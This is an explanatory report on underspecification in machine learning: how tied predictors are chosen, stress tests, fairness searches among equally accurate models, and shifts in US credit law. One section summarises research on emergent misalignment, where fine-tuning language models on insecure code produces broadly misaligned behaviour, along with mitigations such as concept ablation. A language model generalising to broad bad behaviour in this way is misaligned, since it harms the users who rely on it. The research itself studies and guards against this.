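Other training choices also settle ties implicitly. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks on three tabular and two image datasets. Within each group, they varied only one source of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the data, or the dropout pattern.

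Varying the initial weights often gave a wider range of accuracies, so fewer of the 100 networks tied, but those that did tended to disagree more about individual cases. Varying the data order or dropout generally gave more ties and more consistent predictions. On the tabular data, networks with different initial weights also tended to agree least about which inputs mattered, even when they predicted the same class.

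Fixing the random seed produces the same network every time, which makes results reproducible, but the choice of network is still arbitrary. Counting the tied predictors doesn't show how much the choice matters, because in this study the members of larger sets often agreed more.

### Narrow and broad solutions after fine-tuning

A similar ambiguity arises when developers fine-tune a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. The model could fit the examples by behaving badly on that task alone or much more widely. The examples don't distinguish between these solutions because they contain no other tasks. Researchers call the broad outcome emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that it occurs in models of different families and sizes and with different fine-tuning methods, including one that makes only the simplest possible change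 to a matrix of weights.

If the narrow and broad solutions fit equally well, something in training must favour the broad one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for alternatives by training on one narrow task with different learning schedules, which set how the step size changes during training. They found no strong run that behaved better on other questions at a similar or lower training loss.

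This result may arise either because the narrow solution fits the examples less well, which would make the problem a structural conflict, or because it fits just as well but is hard to reach by changing only the schedule. The retraining test for structural conflict, with good behaviour on other tasks as the added requirement, would help distinguish these explanations.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the starting model matters. Its internal activity on the evaluation questions before the narrow fine-tuning predicted how well the fine-tuned model would behave on each question. Similarly, in Yang and Park's city models, the choice of pretrained model explained most of the variation after fine-tuning. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning also changed the model's internal activity in partly the same directions on the training prompts and the evaluation questions. This would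 be expected if the bad examples taught the model something general, but it doesn't explain why training arrived at a general solution.

The outcome can also depend on features of the examples unrelated to their content. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but this turned out to depend largely on the length of the answers. After evening out the lengths while keeping the meaning, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. They conclude that the phenomenon is more brittle than earlier work implied. It appears in many models, but it can still vary greatly with the training data.

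*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* says researchers disagree about the reason for the broad generalisation because they have tested each explanation with different data, models and training methods. It also cites evidence that measured misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Its benchmark therefore pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one and measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, alongside the model's ability and coherence.

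## Choosing by the needs of the application

Averaging, simplicity, small weights and default optimisers all settle a tie without any information about the predictor's intended use. The alternative is to ask what the application requires and keep a tied predictor that meets the requirement. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* makes the case for this, roughly as follows:

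1. Held-out loss cannot separate the predictors in the near-optimal set.
2. Those predictors differ in ways that matter in use.
3. Which differences matter depends on the use.
4. The rule for choosing among them therefore has to come from the use.

For example, a kidney-injury predictor that relies on the hour of a blood test may work well in the hospital whose records it was trained on, but may miss alerts in a hospital with a different routine. A rule for choosing between predictors must therefore take the hospital into account to choose correctly in both.

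Each step has met an objection in the evidence so far:

| Claim | Objection | How far the objection goes |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss cannot separate the predictors | Many ties come from small test sets, and more data would break them | True of many apparent ties, but predictors with equal risk stay tied at any sample size |
| The predictors differ in ways that matter | Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on new data often follows held-out accuracy | True of average accuracy under many shifts, but not of tissue images from a new hospital |
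| Which differences matter depends on the use | A general rule such as simplicity may usually pick a good predictor | Useful when nobody knows the use, but it can pick the classifier that detects ink |

The conclusion also depends on two unstated conditions. The near-optimal set must contain a suitable predictor, which it does not under structural conflict, and the builder must be able to define "suitable".

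### From a requirement to a choice

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the requirement as a statement that a test could prove false. D'Amour and his colleagues call this a contract. "The predictor should understand kidney disease" is too vague, but "moving a patient's record by six hours changes fewer than 1% of alerts" is testable.
2. Turn the statement into a stress test or a constraint on training.
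3. Apply it to the members of the near-optimal set and keep those that pass.
4. Check the chosen predictor on fresh data, for both the requirement and the ordinary loss.

Fresh data matter because the top score in any comparison is partly due to luck. Suppose 50 tied classifiers average 60% on a stress test with 500 cases, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. If their sampling errors are independent, a test this small adds a similar amount of variation to their scores. The top classifier will typically score about 67%, but its true accuracy will be closer to 63.5%.

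The builder should also compare each candidate's loss with that of the original best predictor. Someone who selects for five requirements in turn, each time accepting a predictor half a point worse than the last, could end up with a loss 2.5 points higher without exceeding the tolerance in any single step.

### Three kinds of stress test

The retraining experiments described earlier used three kinds of stress test: by subgroup, on shifted data and with matched pairs. A subgroup test needs no new data, but someone must have recorded the feature that defines the groups. D'Amour and his colleagues split the kidney data by time of day. The best and worst of the 15 predictors were 1.3 points apart on blood tests taken between midnight and 6 a.m., and 2.1 points apart on those taken between 6 p.m. and midnight. The evening group had only a fifth as many blood tests, so some of the extra spread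 may be noise.

HANS is a shifted-data test for predictors that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, a sentence that follows from another tends to repeat its words, so a predictor can do well by counting shared words. HANS uses pairs for which this shortcut fails, such as "the lawyer thanked the judge" and "the judge thanked the lawyer".

D'Amour and his colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT for this task. All scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test, and the rank correlation between that accuracy and accuracy on HANS was only 0.07 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.27). The correlation was about 0.4 for sentences with deliberate spelling errors, so ordinary accuracy gave some guidance there.

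A matched-pair test alters one input at a time and compares the two outputs. If T is the alteration and the requirement is that it should not change the answer, the measure is

share of answers changed = (1/n) · Σ 1[f(T(xᵢ)) ≠ f(xᵢ)].

A consistency test needs no labels, because it checks only whether the predictor is consistent. A predictor that always outputs "no" would pass, so the builder should apply the test only to predictors with near-optimal loss.

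The test also identifies the patients affected, because it pairs each original record with its altered copy. In one version of the kidney experiment, the researchers moved early-morning records to the evening and removed blood results with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Two networks that differed only in their seed lost 1,700 and 1,663 alerts, but only 646 of these were the same.

### Building the requirement into training

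Testing finished predictors works only if some of them pass. If one training run in ten meets the requirement, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one success. But a builder may have several requirements, and the BERT copies' scores on different stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated. If one run in five meets each of three independent requirements, only 0.8% of runs meet all three, and a 90% chance of at least one success takes almost 290 runs.

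It is then cheaper to train for the requirement directly, for instance by minimising

training loss + λ · (degree to which the predictor violates the requirement).

In the earlier example with two equal inputs and an outcome of 2, suppose the builder knows that x₂ will be unreliable in use. Minimising (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + λw₂² gives the weights (2, 0) and keeps the training loss at zero. Any positive λ is enough, because the penalty only has to choose among weights that tie on training loss.

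The size of λ matters under structural conflict. Suppose instead that the outcome is x₁ + 0.5x₂ and the inputs vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1. The best w₂ is then 0.5/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the predictor gives x₂ a weight of 0.25, and its expected squared error rises by 0.06. Removing x₂ raises the error by 0.25.

A builder can also change the training data. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) does this to make language models rely less on associations between gender and profession. It takes Wikipedia sentences that contain gendered words and adds a copy of each with the gender swapped, so a sentence about "the man who pioneered the church" is paired with one about "the woman". A model trained on both versions is less likely to link either gender with the rest of the sentence.

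#### Causal graphs and explanations

Inventing a new penalty or dataset for every application takes a lot of work. D'Amour and his colleagues therefore suggest looking for a common language in which builders could express many different requirements. They name causal graphs and explanations as candidates but do not test either.

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. For the skin-lesion photographs, arrows would run from the disease to the lesion's appearance, from the appearance to the doctor's suspicion, and from the suspicion to the ink. Where nobody marks lesions, the last arrow is missing. The graph shows that the association between ink and disease will disappear there, and the builder can test whether a predictor relies on it by adding or removing ink to make matched pairs of photographs. The builder can't learn from the training photographs which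 association will disappear if they contain few marked benign lesions or unmarked malignant ones.

An explanation describes which parts of an input a prediction depends on. In a method that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed in 2017, an expert marks the parts that should not matter, and training penalises the predictor's sensitivity to them. For a photograph with mⱼ = 1 on inked pixels and 0 elsewhere, a simple penalty of this kind is

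λ · Σ mⱼ · (∂f/∂xⱼ)².

The derivative measures only the effect of small changes. A classifier could be insensitive to slightly darker ink but change its answer when the whole mark disappears, so it would still need the matched-pair test.

*Leveraging Loop Polarity to Reduce Underspecification in Deep Learning* (Martin and Kinney, 2026) takes causal knowledge from system dynamics, the study of feedback in complex systems. A feedback loop has positive polarity if it amplifies a change and negative polarity if it counteracts it. In the SIR model of epidemics, infections cause more infections (a positive loop) but also leave fewer people susceptible (a negative loop). Martin and Kinney measured the polarity of these loops in simulated epidemics and gave it to neural networks as a compact summary of the system's behaviour. The networks then made more reliable inferences on data unlike their training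 data.

The researchers simulated the epidemics with an SIR model, so they knew the true causal structure, which real forecasters would not. Polarity would also not settle every tie. In the earlier epidemic example, the number of infections initially feeds its own growth for both pairs of values. The sign changes only when infections peak, which happens when the susceptible share has fallen to 83% in one case and 33% in the other.

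### Data from the target setting

Sometimes the builder can't describe the requirement but can obtain a few cases from the setting where the predictor will be used. Labeling the cases on which the candidates disagree is most efficient. Lee, Yao and Finn use this approach to choose among the heads of their network.

Suppose two classifiers answer a yes-or-no question and disagree on 30% of new cases, so that exactly one of them is right each time they disagree. If A alone is right on 25% of all cases and B alone on 5%, A is right in five out of six disagreements. A builder who labels 11 of the disagreements and chooses the classifier that is right on most of them has a more than 99% chance of picking A. If the split is 16% to 14%, the builder needs about 600 labels for a 95% chance of picking the better classifier, but choosing the wrong one lowers accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

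The number of labels grows slowly with the number of candidates. If the best of K classifiers is more accurate than every other by at least g, and the builder labels n random cases, the chance of choosing a worse one is at most

(K − 1) · exp(−n·g²/2).

For g = 0.2 and a 5% chance of error, 345 labels are enough for 50 candidates and 380 for 100.

Unlabelled cases are less informative, but they can rule out some predictors. If a share π of patients has a disease and a classifier flags a share s, it must be wrong on at least a share |s − π| of patients. A clinic that knows that about 2% of its patients have melanoma can reject a classifier that flags 20%, because at least about 18% of its answers are wrong. This check doesn't help to choose between two classifiers that each flag 3% of patients but not the same ones.

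### Choosing by the cost of a decision

When a predictor will be used to make a decision, the builder can measure loss on the quantity that determines that decision. *Fast, Optimal, and Targeted Predictions using Parametrized Decision Analysis* (Kowal, 2020) illustrates this with activity records from wearable devices. A researcher may care about a person's average activity, highest activity or time of peak activity, and a predictor that is good for one may be poor for another.

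Suppose a person exercises once a day, with equal probability at 8 a.m. or 6 p.m., and their activity is 10 units at that hour and 0 at the other. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error over the whole day is 5 units at both times, so its peak is 5 even though the person's activity reaches 10 every day.

Kowal starts with a detailed Bayesian model of the full records and then builds a simpler predictor g for each quantity h of interest. For squared error,

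E(h − g)² = E(h − h̄)² + (h̄ − g)²,

where h̄ is the Bayesian model's average prediction of h. The first term on the right doesn't depend on g, so it is enough to fit g to h̄ by ordinary regression, with a penalty on complexity. In the exercise example, h̄ for the highest activity is 10. The method then keeps every simple predictor that has a non-negligible probability of doing nearly as well as the best on new data. The result is a near-optimal set for one decision, and a researcher can build several such sets from the same Bayesian model.

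#### When capacity is limited

A clinic that can follow up only some of its patients needs a predictor that makes good use of those places. Zhang, Tran and Weng (2025), in *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework*, compare the number of true cases a clinic would find with a classifier's help with the number it would find by choosing patients at random. Let π be the share of patients who have the condition and γ the share the clinic can treat. Precision p is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and recall r is the share of patients with the condition whom the classifier flags. Then

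Intervention Efficiency = [ s·p + (γ − s)·(π − s·p)/(1 − s) ] / (γ·π), with s = min(γ, π·r/p).

The classifier flags a share π·r/p of all patients, so s is the share that the clinic treats because they were flagged. The first term counts the true cases among them. If places are left over, the clinic fills them at random from the remaining patients, and the second term counts the true cases among the patients it picks.

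The best classifier can depend on the capacity. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have a condition, and classifiers A and B tie at 96.5% accuracy:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 250 | 650 |
| True cases flagged | 200 | 400 |
| Total errors | 350 | 350 |
| Cases found with 200 places | 160 | 123 |
| Cases found with 1,000 places | 223 | 404 |

With 200 places, random choice would find 10 cases, so Intervention Efficiency is 16 for A and 12.3 for B. With 1,000 places, random choice would find 50, so Intervention Efficiency is 4.5 for A and 8.1 for B. The F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall as 2pr/(p + r), is 0.53 for A and 0.70 for B, so B ranks higher on F1 at either capacity.

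The formula assumes that all flagged patients are equally likely to have the condition. If a classifier also ranks patients by risk, a clinic with few places would treat the highest-ranked patients first and probably find more cases than the formula predicts. With 200 places, B might then do as well as A. Counting the true cases among each classifier's 200 highest-ranked patients would show whether it does.

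Zhang and colleagues also propose a way to choose a predictor when the validation set is small. They make many copies of the validation set, add random noise to the inputs in each, and score every predictor on every copy. They then select the predictor with the highest score at a low percentile, such as the 25th. They compared this method with ordinary selection by validation score on two cancer datasets. When a clinic could treat 10% of patients, their method made the better choice in 60% of repetitions on cervical cancer data, the ordinary method did in 27%, and the rest were ties. On breast cancer data the figures were 52% and 20%.

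These are best-case results, because Zhang and colleagues report the noise level that gave the new method its largest advantage. For F1 on the cervical data, that noise had a standard deviation of 0.000001. Noise that small should hardly change any prediction, so resistance to noise probably doesn't explain the advantage. They also compared the two selection methods under one measure at a time, so their results don't show whether selecting by Intervention Efficiency works better than selecting by F1.

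### Letting experts choose

Experts often find it easier to recognise a bad predictor than to say what a good one must do. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an "interaction bottleneck" in the usual process. An expert sees one model, objects to something in it, and waits while an analyst reformulates the problem and trains another, which may have a different flaw.

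An analyst with a complete list of near-optimal models can search it for models that meet a new requirement, such as that predicted risk must never fall as the number of missed payments rises. Experts can also browse near-optimal decision trees with TimberTrek, which can display the 1,365 best small trees for the COMPAS data, for example. GAM Changer lets an expert edit a model that adds up one curve for each variable. Editing can move the model out of the near-optimal set, so the builder has to measure its loss again.

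On a set of credit records, Rudin and colleagues found that boosted trees were 72% accurate and logistic regression was 73% accurate. Scrambling an external risk score raised the boosted trees' loss by 18% but the logistic regression's by only 2%. A lender who expects the external score to change could reasonably prefer the logistic regression.

Rudin and colleagues say that people can easily explore even hundreds of millions of models if a tool organises them well. This is their view of what the tools make possible, and they do not report an experiment on whether the models experts choose perform better in use. An expert may also prefer a tree because it matches a mistaken belief. If the expert writes down the reason for the choice, that reason can be tested on fresh data.

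### Steering a fine-tuned language model

Nobody can read a large language model as one reads a small tree, but developers can sometimes find parts of its internal activity that correspond to a recognisable concept. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues used this in 2025 to influence how a model generalises from narrow fine-tuning. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning, starts by identifying directions in the internal activity that represent unwanted concepts. If a is the activity at some layer and u is such a direction, with length 1, fine-tuning replaces a with

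a − (a·u)u.

This removes the component along u, so training cannot reduce the loss by using it. The developer doesn't have to change the training examples or collect any from other tasks, but someone has to recognise the unwanted concept.

Casademunt and colleagues applied the method to emergent misalignment and reported about ten times fewer misaligned answers, with no drop in performance on the narrow task. This is some evidence that the narrow and broad solutions tie on training loss and that ordinary training favours the broad one. It is not proof, because equal task performance does not guarantee equal loss and measured misalignment can depend on features such as answer length.

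### Whether meeting a requirement costs accuracy

D'Amour and his colleagues conjecture that when underspecification is the main problem, adding requirements need not reduce held-out performance. In one sense this is true by definition, since every predictor in the near-optimal set has a risk within ε of the best. But it takes evidence to show how often the set contains a predictor that meets a real requirement.

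The researchers' own example is the kidney-injury predictor that they retrained without time stamps. In a single preliminary run, it scored 0.368 on the usual measure, slightly above the range of 0.346 to 0.366 for the 15 predictors that had time stamps. The researchers could still recover the time of day from the network's internal activity with 85% accuracy, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four six-hour periods. Removing the time stamps therefore did not lower the score in this run, but the experiment does not show that a predictor can do without information about hospital routine, because other inputs, such as the pattern of blood tests, evidently carried the same information.

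Webster and colleagues compared training on gender-swapped sentences with increasing dropout as ways to reduce a language model's reliance on gender. The table gives results for the large version of BERT. Reliance on gender is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the share of women in each profession, so zero is ideal.

| | Original | More dropout | Swapped sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
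| Reliance on gender, pronoun task | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reliance on gender, sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Performance, pronoun task | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Performance, sentence similarity | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The swapped sentences lowered scores by at most one point. Dropout lowered the score on the pronoun task by five points. Its average on sentence similarity also fell, but the results varied so much between runs (standard deviation 0.15) that a few failed runs may have caused the drop. On ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, neither method lowered scores by more than about a point.

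A loss of accuracy after retraining can come from the method used to meet a requirement rather than from the requirement. A builder who had tried only dropout on BERT might have concluded that making the model rely less on gender also makes it less accurate. However, the swapped sentences did not weaken the link between gender and errors in a third task, identifying a person's profession from a biography. Webster and colleagues advise caution about that result because they found wrong labels in the data.

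The table compares one pretrained model of each kind, so the results might not hold for other pretraining seeds. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, repeated the test with 25 copies of the smaller, standard version of BERT, each pretrained from a different seed. They trained each copy a little further on gender-swapped text and compared the result with the original copy. Average reliance on gender in the pronoun task fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001), while accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points (p = 0.21).

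The p-value for accuracy does not show that accuracy stayed the same. If the estimate's errors roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 1.4 points to a gain of 0.6. This interval supports a tie at a tolerance of two points but not at one. Sellam and colleagues also measured accuracy on the same specially written sentences they used to measure reliance on gender, so the figure is not ordinary held-out accuracy.

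Before the extra training, reliance on gender already ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the 25 seeds, so a builder could have found a copy with low reliance by testing them all. However, the test covered only 60 professions, so some of the lowest scores would be due to luck. Each pretraining run also took four and a half days on 16 specialised processors, while the extra training added only 2.5% to the number of steps.

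## Choosing for fairness among equally accurate predictors

Webster and colleagues wanted a language model that relied less on gender, which is an example of choosing a predictor for fairness. Fairness has the most developed theory, experiments and law of all the requirements an application can impose. Researchers usually measure it as a gap between groups. The gap may be in approval rates, as when a bank approves 60% of men and 50% of women, or in error rates, such as the share of creditworthy applicants the bank refuses.

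### Why accuracy cannot justify the more harmful predictor

A company whose predictor disadvantages one group often defends it as the most accurate available. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, answer that many predictors usually reach the same accuracy. If one of them has a smaller gap between groups, the company could use it without losing accuracy, so the need for accuracy can't explain why it uses the more harmful one.

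Under this argument, a lender might still prefer the more harmful predictor for another reason, such as that it is easier to explain or cheaper to run, but it would have to state that reason and defend it. The lender may not know that a fairer predictor exists unless it searches for one.

When a lender switches to a fairer predictor, some people are rejected whom the old one would have approved. Black and colleagues cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim's reply that nobody is entitled to have a lender choose one predictor over another that is equally accurate.

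### Searching for the fairest member

The search minimises the gap between groups over all predictors f with R(f) ≤ R_min + ε. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* solves this optimisation problem for the largest possible near-optimal set, which includes every assignment of "yes" or "no" to N people that stays within the tolerance.

An ideal predictor would use each person's true probability p of a positive outcome, such as repaying a loan, and predict "yes" when p is above 0.5. Reversing its prediction for one person adds |2p − 1| expected errors. If p is 0.45, "no" is right 55% of the time and "yes" 45%, so the reversal adds 0.1 expected errors.

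Suppose a bank has 600 male and 400 female applicants and approves 60% of the men and 50% of the women. Approving one more woman narrows the gap in approval rates by 1/400, or 0.25 percentage points, and refusing one more man narrows it by 1/600, or about 0.17 points. Approving 40 more women whose average p is 0.45 closes the gap but adds four expected errors among the 1,000 applicants, which lowers expected accuracy by 0.4 points.

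Choosing the reversals that narrow the gap most within a limit on errors is a knapsack problem, like packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. Such problems are hard in general, but this one is easy because every useful reversal within a group narrows the gap by the same amount. The program can therefore start with the reversals that add the least error in each of the two groups, and only has to find how many to take from each.

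In tests on credit data for 1,000 people and health data for 184,308, the search removed the whole gap in positive predictions while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On income data for 46,443 people, removing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. The true probabilities are unknown for real people, so the experiments used estimates from ordinary predictors.

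A lender probably couldn't use the solution directly. Choosing the reversals that reduce accuracy least in each group means setting a different cut-off for each group, such as 0.5 for men and a little less for women. Black and colleagues note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from considering sex in their decisions. Legal scholars disagree about how far developers may use such information while building a predictor. One cautious approach is to train many predictors without it and compare their gaps afterwards, which resembles drawing predictors from the near-optimal set at random.

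### How a random member compares

Most members of this largest possible set use nearly the whole tolerance, because there are far more ways to make many changes than few. If each reversal adds 0.1 expected errors and the tolerance is one percentage point, or 10 errors per 1,000 people, a member can reverse up to 100 of the 1,000 answers. There are about nine times as many ways to choose 100 people out of 1,000 as to choose 99, so about 89% of members reverse exactly 100. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* proves a general version of this for large datasets and small tolerances.

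A random member therefore gives up about as much accuracy as the tolerance allows, but most of that loss comes from changes that do little for fairness. It reverses predictions in both groups and in both directions, so many of the changes cancel out in their effect on the gap. In the credit data, the fairest of 40 random members at a tolerance of two points had a gap about 46% smaller than the starting predictor's, while the direct search closed the gap completely at 0.4 points. In the health data, random draws from the full set hardly helped.

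Predictors that a company would actually train tend to use much less than the full tolerance. When the researchers trained linear predictors with varied settings, those within the tolerance used on average only about 40% of it on the credit data, 15% on the income data and 2% on the health data. Random linear predictors also reduced the gap in the health data more than random members of the full set did. The result about the edge of the tolerance describes all possible labellings, so it doesn't show that a fairer trained predictor must use the full tolerance.

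### A study of prison releases in Catalonia

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, searched for fairer predictors with data from RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. RisCanvi scores inform decisions about parole and prison conditions.

The researchers built a dataset of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 features of each prisoner. They counted a person as a recidivist if a crime committed within five years of release led to a new prison term. Their predictors are scoring systems that add up whole-number points. No points are negative, so that progress in rehabilitation can never raise a score. The researchers used an optimisation program to search for the most accurate scoring system, and then for others within a tolerance of its accuracy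 that had a smaller gap in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

Ten runs produced 78 scoring systems at a tolerance of one percentage point. The program ran out of time before it could prove that any of them was optimal, so the 78 are a sample of the near-optimal set. They weighted the features differently, but two chosen at random made the same prediction about a released prisoner 91% of the time. If each had erred on 35% of people and the errors had overlapped as little as possible, pairs would have agreed only about 54% of the time on average. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people in the test set.

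Singh and Castillo propose settling the remaining cases by giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 assigns, based on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. The table gives results in percent for 1,881 people released in 2019. The gap is the largest difference in false positive rates between any two groups, in percentage points. CatBoost is a boosted-tree method that an outside audit had recommended to replace RisCanvi.

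| | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Gap, training data | Gap, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5 | 5.2 | 84.3 | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| CatBoost | 63.6 | 46.6 | 12.1 | 17.8 | 11.4 |
| Most accurate scoring system found | 64.6 | 43.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 2.5 |
| Lowest risk among the 78 | 71.2 | 27.8 | 31.1 | 14.2 | 0.5 |

Compared with the single scoring system, the lowest-risk rule wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people but missed about 77 more who later reoffended. Much of its gain in accuracy comes from flagging fewer people, which helps because recidivists made up about 55% of the training data but only 29% of the test data. A higher cut-off on a single scoring system might have produced a similar gain.

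The rule also depends on how many predictors the builder finds. Each new one can lower a person's predicted risk but never raise it, so a thorough enough search would leave hardly anyone flagged. It suits only decisions in which every person can receive the favourable outcome, so it can't allocate a fixed number of loans or hospital beds.

### Gaps that shrink only on the sample

Before anyone had searched for a fairer alternative, the single scoring system in Catalonia had a false positive gap of 30 points in the training data and 2.5 points in the 2019 test data. Chance doesn't fully explain the drop, because the two sets cover different years and the training data for 2015 to 2018 include only recidivists. But the drop shows how poorly a gap in one dataset can predict the gap in another.

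Chance also affects the measured gaps. If the test set had the same mix of nationals and foreigners as the full dataset, the standard error of the gap in their false positive rates was about 2.6 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a gap of 0.5 points from one of 2.5. The uncertainty is greater for small groups. Women made up under 4% of releases, so the test set would include about 70 women.

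Searching for the fairest predictor makes the problem worse because the best result is partly luck, as with other stress tests. Suppose 50 tied predictors all have the same true gap in approval rates, and each pair disagrees on 9% of the 400 women and 9% of the 600 men in the test data. The difference between any two measured gaps then has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. If the errors in the measured gaps vary independently around a common value, the best of the 50 will look about three points fairer than it is. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* avoids this by measuring disparity with estimated probabilities for a fixed group of people. A company that uses its chosen predictor on new applicants still faces the problem, so it needs fresh data to check the gap.

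### Outcomes that depend on the pick

A predictor that treats groups fairly can still leave an individual with a complaint. Black and colleagues argue that a lender can't cite accuracy to justify refusing an applicant whom an equally accurate predictor would have approved. The choice of predictor may also affect what the applicant can do to get approved. One predictor might refuse her because of her income, which she can try to raise, and another because of her age, which she can't change.

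Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points among three credit bureaus. They think much of this disagreement comes from differences between equally accurate predictors, assuming that the bureaus have similar information and aims. Differences in the bureaus' records could also explain some of it.

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* calculates who is most exposed. For a large dataset, the share of members that reverse the ideal predictor's answer for a person with probability p is

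q = 1 / (1 + exp(C · |2p − 1|)),

where C depends on the data and falls as the tolerance grows. If the values of |2p − 1| are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they roughly are in the credit data, C is about 29 at a tolerance of 0.1 points and 6.4 at two points. For someone with p = 0.6, the answer changes in 0.3% of members at the narrower tolerance and 22% at the wider one. Averaged over everyone in the credit data, a tolerance of two points led to reversals for 12% of people.

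Optimising for fairness changes whose decisions are reversed. At the tolerance that just closed the gap in the credit data, random members reversed the decision for 6.2% of women and 5.1% of men, while the fairest member reversed it for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. The paper treats this as exposing women to more arbitrary decisions. However, the search makes only changes that narrow the gap, so these women moved from refusal to approval.

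Creel and Hellman hold that arbitrariness becomes a problem only when one predictor shuts someone out everywhere, as when every lender uses the same credit score. On that view, variety among tied predictors protects applicants because they can try another lender. Black and colleagues accept that benefit but point out that US credit law requires lenders to explain refusals even when applicants can go elsewhere.

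### Hiding a preferred result

A developer who wants a particular outcome can look for a tied predictor that produces it and cite accuracy as the reason for choosing it. Black and colleagues warn that the predictor's inputs can hide this aim. They describe two credit-scoring models that always make the same predictions, although one appears to rely on gender and the other on income and tax payments. A developer could deploy the second and truthfully say that it doesn't use gender, even though women would get the same predictions as under the first.

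The choice of measure can also hide a result. Someone defending RisCanvi against CatBoost could cite its smaller gap in false positives (7.5 points against 11.4) and leave out its larger gap in false negatives (15.0 points against 5.4).

### Documented rules, votes and random draws

Black and colleagues propose that developers write down and justify a "meta-rule", a list of conditions that any acceptable predictor must meet. Their example for loans requires accuracy above 95%, inputs only from recent banking activity, and nearly equal true positive rates across groups. The rule should limit the disparity between groups directly, because removing an input such as gender may leave it unchanged. Developers should also record the time, money and data they had for the search, so that an auditor can judge whether they looked hard enough. Such a record makes it harder to conceal a choice, but an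 auditor would still depend on the developer to report every candidate.

If several predictors satisfy the rule, Black and colleagues suggest different ways to choose among them. A government agency, which has a special duty to be consistent, could take a majority vote of the predictors. For minor, repeated decisions such as which advertisement to show, a program could draw a new predictor at random each time. Private lenders could each draw one predictor at random and use it for everybody.

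Suppose an applicant applies to five lenders, and 30% of the acceptable predictors would approve her. If all five lenders use the majority vote, they all refuse her. If each lender independently picks one of the predictors at random, the chance that all five refuse her is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A random draw gives her a chance of approval, but it doesn't give her a reason for the result. Singh and Castillo cite evidence that people often dislike decisions made this way. They also object that a majority vote is harder to interpret than a single scoring system.

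### Less discriminatory alternatives in US law

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group more than another. A disparate-impact case has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a company's system gives groups different rates of access to, for example, loans or jobs.
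2. The company argues that its business needs the system.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need.

A fairer predictor within the near-optimal set is such an alternative. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* reports that scholars including Black have argued since 2024 that companies should have to search for one before they deploy a model. Some businesses, mainly financial institutions, already do this search.

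Federal policy has since moved away from disparate impact. On 22 April 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removes the disparate-impact test from the regulation implementing ECOA. The rule took effect on 21 July. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) adds that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement of lending law. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, a consumer law group's criticism of the rule, links it to an April 2025 executive order that directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement.

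The bureau's reason is that ECOA's text lacks the language about effects found in other discrimination statutes. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* explains that the earlier regulation had relied on the law's legislative history instead. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* leaves open whether courts will accept the new reading.

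The rule matters most for credit cards, personal loans, car loans and some business credit. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws that allow such claims remain in force, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out. The rule doesn't affect employment law, where Title VII of the Civil Rights Act expressly allows disparate-impact claims. So the legal pressure to search for a fairer predictor among those that tie now depends on the product and the state.

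Deliberate discrimination in lending is still illegal, and that includes picking a tied predictor because it disadvantages one race. But Venable reports that the bureau now looks for direct evidence of intent, and a developer who says the choice was based on accuracy may leave none.

### Individual performance under the EU AI Act

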